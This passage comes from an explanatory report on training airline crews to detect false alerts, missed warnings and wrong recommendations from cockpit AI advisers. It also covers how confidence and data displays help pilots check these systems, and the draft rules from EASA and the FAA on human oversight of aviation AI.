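This is better evidence than the Berlin experiments that a skill can transfer to new situations, and the participants were pilots. But they faced an aircraft that handled badly, and a pilot can feel that something is wrong when the controls respond strangely. A missed warning or a plausible but wrong recommendation may feel entirely normal. Varied training may therefore make pilots better at working out a problem they have noticed without making them better at noticing it.

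This result fits with the other experiments. People watched an aid more closely when its reliability varied, and in Helsdingen and colleagues' study, prompts for critical thinking worked better when tasks came in random order. All three results support mixing false alerts and missed warnings within a session. If a block of false alerts were followed by a block of missed warnings, a crew could work out the rule and apply it.

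### Training awareness and making people accountable

Some courses teach situational awareness as a general skill instead of exposing crews to a particular system's errors. The best-known course for airline crews came from Enhanced Safety through Situation Awareness Integration (ESSAI), a European project of the early 2000s. It combined teaching about situational awareness and threat management with simulator practice. In the project's evaluation, crews who took the course did better on measures of both skills than crews who had not.

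That result came from airline pilots working in pairs, and it supports teaching awareness to crews. It does not show how many more of a decision aid's errors they would have caught. A crew with good awareness of the flight should notice more of these errors, but a general awareness score could also rise because pilots plan further ahead or share information better, even if they treat a silent warning system the same way as before.

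Accountability is easier to introduce, since it needs only an announcement. In a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-bias errors. What people have to answer for therefore matters, and an airline that asks crews only about delays and fuel gives them a reason to accept a quick answer.

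Mosier and colleagues had found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. Pilots already risk their licences and their lives on their decisions, so being told by an experimenter that they are accountable may add little. Neither experiment tested whether people kept checking once they were no longer held accountable. Accountability seems most useful in debriefing, where an instructor can ask which reading supported a decision as well as whether it worked out.

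### What airline training already covers

Many airlines no longer have every pilot repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres at each simulator session. In evidence-based training, an airline chooses topics based on accidents, flight data and training records, and gives more time to what crews find difficult. In competency-based training, instructors grade observable behaviour, such as communication, workload management, situational awareness and decision-making, as well as whether the pilot completed a manoeuvre within limits. Airlines usually use the two together.

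These programmes already cover much of what a crew needs to question an aid. Instructors assess whether pilots cross-check information, speak up about discrepancies and revise a plan. In one established technique, the instructor sits in a pilot's seat and makes a deliberate mistake that the other pilot has to notice. An exercise with a faulty decision aid would work the same way, except that the system would make the mistake. But simulators often can't produce a believable false recommendation, or suppress one warning while the rest of the aircraft behaves normally.

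Recent proposals extend these programmes to AI. In *Training Challenges in Human–AI Teaming*, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) want instructors to treat confusion as something they can observe and assess. Good crews would say when they do not understand a recommendation, point out how it differs from what they expected, then divide the workload and resolve the doubt. Training has mostly dealt with confusion about which mode the autopilot was in, but Ziakkas and colleagues argue that confusion about why an AI system made a recommendation can go unnoticed for longer. They also want debriefings to cover confusion that crews handled well, which a discussion of mistakes would miss.

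Ziakkas and colleagues describe AI systems that adapt as they operate, which PilotEye does not do. Pilots using a fixed system would do better to learn its weaknesses than to watch for it changing in flight. Ziakkas and colleagues also propose scenarios of ambiguous AI behaviour with no clear right or wrong answer. These are good for practising discussion, but instructors can't use them to judge whether a crew has learned to tell good advice from bad, because the instructor would need to know whether the advice was good.

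*Harnessing Emerging Technologies to Enhance Decision-Making in Competency-Based Training and Assessment* (Henneberry, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) lists things an instructor could measure, including how long a crew takes to detect a problem, when a pilot challenges a decision, how many options the crew considers and how accurately it judges risk. These measures would show more than a pass or fail. For example, an early challenge that the captain dismisses points to a different problem from no challenge at all.

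Henneberry and colleagues also propose AI software that monitors training sessions and suggests questions for the debriefing, with the instructor making the final decisions. This software could itself wrongly report that a crew missed something they had seen, or fail to detect a real lapse. Instructors could also come to accept its output as readily as pilots accept an AI adviser's.

Neither paper reports a trial. Henneberry and colleagues say that researchers still need to confirm that the training carries over to normal operations. Which scenarios to use is also a research question. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (2026) set out to identify which events pilots find most unexpected and how they manage them.

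### An example session

The session below is an example built from these findings, and nobody has tested it as a syllabus. It is for a two-pilot airliner with ordinary warning systems and an AI adviser that monitors the flight and ranks diversion airports.

The four events that matter most are a true alert, a false alert, a missed warning and a plausible wrong recommendation. If the session included only these, a crew could score three out of four by rejecting everything, because the system is wrong in three of them. The session therefore adds a sound recommendation and a quiet stretch in which nothing is wrong, so the system is right in three of the six events.

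Each event has its own segment of about 12 minutes that starts from a saved position in the simulator, so the instructor can shuffle the order for every crew without one event causing the next. In each segment the crew also has to manage radio calls, checklists and a flight path, because people with nothing else to do watch an aid more closely than they would on a real flight.

| Segment | What happens | Error of too much trust | Error of too much doubt |
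|---|---|---|---|
| True alert | "Pull up" in cloud, with high ground ahead | – | Delays the climb to check |
| False alert | A message reports low oil pressure, but a separate gauge and the oil temperature are normal | Shuts down a healthy engine | – |
| Missed warning | Fuel is leaking and no message appears | Has not noticed by the second fuel check | – |
| Wrong recommendation | After a passenger falls ill, the adviser ranks first an airport whose runway is closed tonight | Accepts the airport | – |
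| Sound recommendation | The adviser ranks the best airport first | – | Rejects it, or is still checking at the agreed decision time |
| Quiet stretch | A busy descent with every system working | – | Acts on a fault that isn't there, or neglects other tasks to look for one |

In every segment where the system is wrong, the crew must have a way to discover the error. In the fuel leak segment, suppose the aircraft departed with 12,000 kg of fuel and the flow meters show that the engines have burned 5,000 kg. The tanks should hold 7,000 kg, but their gauges show 6,400 kg. Ten minutes later the gap has grown to 800 kg. A pilot who predicts the figure before looking will see the difference at the first check, while one who asks only whether there is enough fuel to reach the destination may miss it at both checks. In the segment with the wrong recommendation, the crew can find the runway closure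 in the notices they received before the flight.

The false alert used in training should be one that the aircraft's checklist allows the crew to question. A false "pull up" near the ground would teach crews the hesitation that a real one is meant to prevent. Crews need to know about false terrain warnings caused by satellite-navigation interference, but an instructor can cover those separately, at cruising altitude, using the operator's procedure.

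In the briefing, the instructor should tell the crew that the system may be right or wrong, without revealing the order of its correct and incorrect outputs, and that they will have to give the evidence behind each decision in the debriefing. The instructor should also say that the session contains far more errors than a year of flying would, because pilots might otherwise overestimate how often the system fails.

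After each segment, before discussing it, the two pilots spend a minute or two separately writing down the system's output, which readings they checked and what those readings were. Their notes can distinguish a pilot who never looked at a reading from one who looked but did not take it in, as the questions in the Berlin experiment did. They can also show that one pilot had a doubt and did not mention it. The instructor then replays the moment when the evidence first became visible. This matters most for the missed warning, because a crew that overlooked the evidence will otherwise think the segment went well.

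The instructor keeps two scores, each out of three, one for errors made by trusting the system too much and one for errors made by doubting it too much. A combined score would not distinguish a crew that accepts everything from one that rejects everything, because both make three errors. The time between the first visible sign of a system error and the crew's first spoken doubt is also worth recording.

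Six segments are too few to measure one crew's judgement precisely, but an airline can pool the results of many crews. H is the share of the system's errors that crews reject or notice, and F is the share of its correct outputs, including correct silence, that they wrongly reject. The airline can then use the same d′ and c that describe people using a detector, where d′ is the crews' ability to tell errors from correct outputs and c is their reluctance to reject an output. The figures below are invented.

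| | Errors caught (H) | Correct outputs rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| After course A | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| After course B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Course B has improved crews' judgement, while Course A has made crews more suspicious and slightly worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. Some of the outputs that Course A crews now reject would be true alerts. An airline that counted only the errors caught would rate the two courses equally. Ignoring a "pull up" alert is far more serious than rejecting a sound recommendation, but the calculation puts both on one scale, so the airline should also look at each segment separately.

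Testing crews on the same six events wouldn't show what they have learned, because later crews will have heard about the fuel leak from earlier ones. A fair retest would come several months later and use the same kinds of error in different systems, such as a missing traffic alert or a recommended route through icing. It should also include at least one kind of error not covered in training, since the Berlin students who had learned to catch missed faults were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis.

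## What must designers and regulators provide so that pilots can check the system?

Even a well-trained crew can check only what the system shows. If the adviser in the invented diversion had shown only a green icon, the crew would have had to think of asking about the runway and the age of the weather report, then look elsewhere for the answers.

Pilots need five things from the designer to check an output, and each takes some time or attention. The amounts given below are estimates, not measurements.

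| What the pilot needs | Example | What it costs the crew |
|---|---|---|
| The data behind the output | "2,200 m needed, dry runway, weather from 13:20" | A few seconds to read, longer if it is on another page |
| The system's confidence | A fainter box around a doubtful aircraft | An extra judgement for each doubtful output |
| The conditions it was built for | "Daylight only, visibility above three miles" | Study before the flight and recall during it |
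| Notice that it has left those conditions or failed | "Traffic camera unavailable: low light" | One more alert, perhaps at a busy moment |
| A way to override it | A switch that stops an automatic turn | About a second to use, but longer to decide, and the crew must remember to switch the function back on |

### Showing the data and the limits

A diversion adviser could rerun its ranking with each input changed and display the change that would alter the answer, such as "B ranks first if A's runway is wet". Displaying every input would swamp the crew, but this takes one line, and the first officer can see from it what to ask the tower. However, the adviser can only vary inputs it has. The program that ranked Hanover first had no data on traffic, so it could not have shown that traffic would change the result.

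For a language-model assistant, the equivalent is to show the manual page beside the answer. A pilot who asks about flaps can then see whether the page is for the right aircraft and supports the answer. The check might take half a minute, which is acceptable before take-off but not during an engine failure.

Pilots also need to know when they can no longer rely on the absence of an alert. A camera-based traffic detector should show one indication when it is working and has found nothing, and a separate notice when its camera can't get a clear enough view to detect traffic. The designer also has to keep this notice from flickering. If it appeared whenever visibility fell below three miles and cleared as soon as visibility rose above three, it could come and go every few seconds in patchy haze. Clearing it only above four miles would prevent most of this, but the notice would then sometimes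 stay on when the detector was working. The notice can also fail to appear when it should, because the monitor that triggers it can miss errors.

An override also needs protection against misuse. The US rule on crew alerting in airliners, section 25.1322 of the federal aviation regulations, requires a way to silence an alert that is caused by a fault and interferes with flying the aircraft. Crews must not be able to operate this control by accident or reflex, and the flight deck must clearly show that the alert is off. The Superjet's captain switched off a true terrain warning within ten seconds, so a manufacturer also has to decide how easy an override should be to reach.

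### When does it help to show confidence?

A confidence figure is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the outputs marked "80%" are right. An adviser that is right 95% of the time and shows 95% beside every recommendation is calibrated, but its figure does not help the crew choose which recommendations to check. The figure helps with that only if it tends to be lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones.

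Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful. A check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors.

| What the crew checks | Errors caught, out of 50 | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40 | 2,000 minutes |
| Only doubtful outputs, when they include 41 of the errors | 33 | 200 minutes |
| Only doubtful outputs, when the marks are unrelated to errors | 4 | 200 minutes |

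Informative marks give the crew about four-fifths of the benefit in a tenth of the time. But if the marks are uninformative, the display does harm when it leads the crew to stop checking everything else. Designers should therefore have to show how many of the system's errors fall among its confident outputs, in the conditions where crews will use the system.

In Jourdan's experiment with licensed pilots, showing the system's confidence helped with false detections but barely with misses. Most research on confidence displays has not used pilots. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues had people read a language model's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers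 reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The participants were answering test questions without time pressure, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a cockpit. But an assistant's wording affects a pilot's confidence whether or not the designer intended it to, and a fluent paragraph about flap settings can be more persuasive than a percentage.

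### Making the pilot think first

Another approach is to have the pilot form a view before seeing the system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people recruited online, who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI suggested swaps, some of them wrong. Depending on the version, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, had to ask for it, or had to wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

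Nobody in that study was flying an aircraft, and a wrong choice had no serious consequences. Its result fits the finding that the word "Verify" on a display did not help Skitka's students, since they could ignore the word, whereas a person asked for a choice has to make one. But if the system required a choice on every flight, pilots would probably learn to enter anything to make the answer appear.

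Pilots need time to reach a first choice, so such a prompt is unsuitable for a collision warning. For diversions, the system could display the question "Where would you go if you had to land within half an hour?" during a quiet part of the cruise. Preparing this way saved pilots time during the medical emergency in the diversion experiment. The crew can also compare their early answer with the later recommendation, but the comparison helps only if they take any disagreement seriously.

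### What EASA proposes

European rules on these points are still in draft. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications responding to the part of the EU's 2024 AI Act on high-risk systems. Article 14 of the Act says that people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". These duties take effect for aircraft through aviation rules, so EASA has to write its own.

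*Navigating the Runway*, an article in the trade publication Halldale, reports EASA's explanation of the draft. Manufacturers and operators would have to define the conditions in which a system will work, show that its training and test data represent those conditions, monitor the system in service, and keep traceable records. The draft initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow a system to keep learning in operation. EASA says explainability and human-centred design are meant to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene.

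The draft's provision on human-centred design, DS.AI.170, covers explanations during operation, situational awareness shared between the person and the system, the division of tasks, and error management, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone blog 120magl. EASA's concept paper of March 2024, intended as a basis for the rules, has separate sections for managing errors and managing failures. The distinction is useful because either can happen without the other, as when a pilot misreads a working system.

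EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask applicants how they have handled alerts, explanations, override and training, and also, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" A manufacturer that expects a busy pilot to notice a silent failure would struggle to answer yes, given the experiments on missed warnings.

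These questions do not specify what the training should contain. The Berlin experiments suggest that crews should experience each kind of error in a simulator, but an applicant could answer a general question about training with a slide presentation. More detail could come in a second proposal, which would connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the project list the pilot licensing and training regulation among the affected rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal. EASA's September account of its recent AI work does not mention it.

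The comment period on the first proposal ran until 10 February 2026, according to 120magl. EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, accepted comments until 12 August, and was still calling it a proposed issue in September. Neither the first proposal nor the concept paper is binding.

An anonymous essay, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), summarises the opening chapters of Issue 03, which separate the explanation a pilot needs during a flight from the technical detail that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. A pilot should get the right information, which may be very little, at the right level of detail and the right moment. This division is sensible because a map of a network's internal activity would only distract a pilot looking for a glider.

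### The FAA's approach

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA plans to work within existing aviation rules as far as it can and to start with lower-risk uses. The roadmap separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. It also warns against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible, while EASA has a category for "human-AI teaming". The difference in language matters if it leads a crew or a court to treat the software as a colleague who shared the decision.

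Existing US rules cover part of what a pilot needs. Section 25.1302 requires cockpit equipment in airliners to behave in a way that is "predictable and unambiguous" to the crew and to let them intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help them manage their own errors. EASA has a nearly identical rule for large aeroplanes. Neither rule was written with neural networks in mind, and it is debatable whether a detector is predictable if nobody can list the images it will misread.

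### Who should carry the burden?

Pilots' associations, developers and human-factors critics disagree about how much checking anyone can fairly ask of a crew.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) want pilots to keep full control and be able to override anything an AI system does. Their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, argues that AI should present options, "never a fixed outcome", and show how it selected them and how confident it is. The associations want calibrated trust, in proportion to what a system can do, and reject attempts to promote trust as a form of branding. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a system showed the crew.

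Their best argument is that if pilots are accountable for the outcome, they need enough understanding and authority to control it. ECA and IFALPA add that unclear liability could tempt people to protect themselves from blame rather than seek the best outcome. For example, a captain might follow a doubtful recommendation because rejecting it would be harder to defend afterwards.

The position is harder to defend where it rules out any "black box" whose decisions nobody can trace. Taken literally, this would exclude PilotEye, which only directs the pilot's eyes to a patch of sky. Its internal workings matter less than those of a system that ranks diversion airports, because the pilot can confirm a detection by looking. EASA applies similar reasoning to software tools used by aviation organisations, which may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output.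 However, checking PilotEye's detections does not reveal aircraft it has missed, so the developer has to provide the evidence on misses. Offering options does not prevent bias either. The diversion program could mark up to three airports, and it still misled most of the pilots who saw only its recommendations.

ECA also told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could be read as giving AI "even limited" operational authority. This directly conflicts with EASA's draft, which covers Level 2 systems that can carry out actions under supervision. The disagreement may have little practical effect for some years, because EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, according to Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, in the same article.

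Developers point to the errors that pilots make without help. The pilot in the PilotEye example had not seen the glider, and more transparency would not have revealed it. If regulators demand explanations that no neural network can provide, the collisions such a network could have prevented will continue, and nobody will attribute them to the rule. EASA accepts part of this argument and says that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit. According to mefby, Issue 03 would go further and let a system that makes operations safer overall qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

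The benefit is difficult to prove. If a system completes n independent flights without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is about 0.05. Three hundred flights without a failure therefore show only that failures are rarer than 1 in 100, and it takes about three million to show that they are rarer than one in a million. Issue 03 would let developers collect such evidence in "shadow operations", in which the system runs but pilots don't use it. This can show how often the system errs, but not whether pilots would look out of the window less once they had it.

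Human-factors critics doubt that a crew can be the safeguard at all. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers install automation because it does the job better than a person, then ask the person to check that it works properly. If a crew caught 80% of a system's errors and wrongly rejected 2% of its correct outputs, it would still miss one error in five.

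| How often the system is wrong | Correct outputs rejected for each error caught |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,500 |

As the system improves, the same vigilance produces more mistaken rejections for each error caught. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the crew's scepticism is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does more than 25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This assumes that crews still catch 80% of errors when errors become rare, which is optimistic, since steady reliability made people worse at catching them in the experiments.

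One reply is that the 2% can change. A crew that can see the age of a weather report has less reason to reject good advice, so better information reduces mistaken rejections as well as acceptance of bad advice. Many rejections also do little harm, such as choosing a slightly more distant airport. And a crew can catch an error that no designer foresaw, as the two pilots did when they ignored the adviser's list and thought of the traffic at Hanover. These replies justify keeping the pilot's authority, but not relying on the pilot to catch a known weakness.

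The distinction affects the safety case that a manufacturer submits to a regulator. Suppose an adviser gives a dangerous recommendation once in 10,000 flights. If crews reject 99% of these recommendations, as the manufacturer assumes, a crew accepts one once in a million flights. If crews reject only 25%, as the Hanover group that saw only recommendations did, a crew accepts one about once in 13,000 flights, or 75 times as often. That group was small and the scenario was designed to mislead, but the manufacturer would also need evidence for its 99% figure.

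Such evidence would be expensive to collect. By the same rule of three, about 300 crews would all have to reject a wrong recommendation to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of crews do so. Each crew could take part only once, because after the first wrong recommendation it would expect another.
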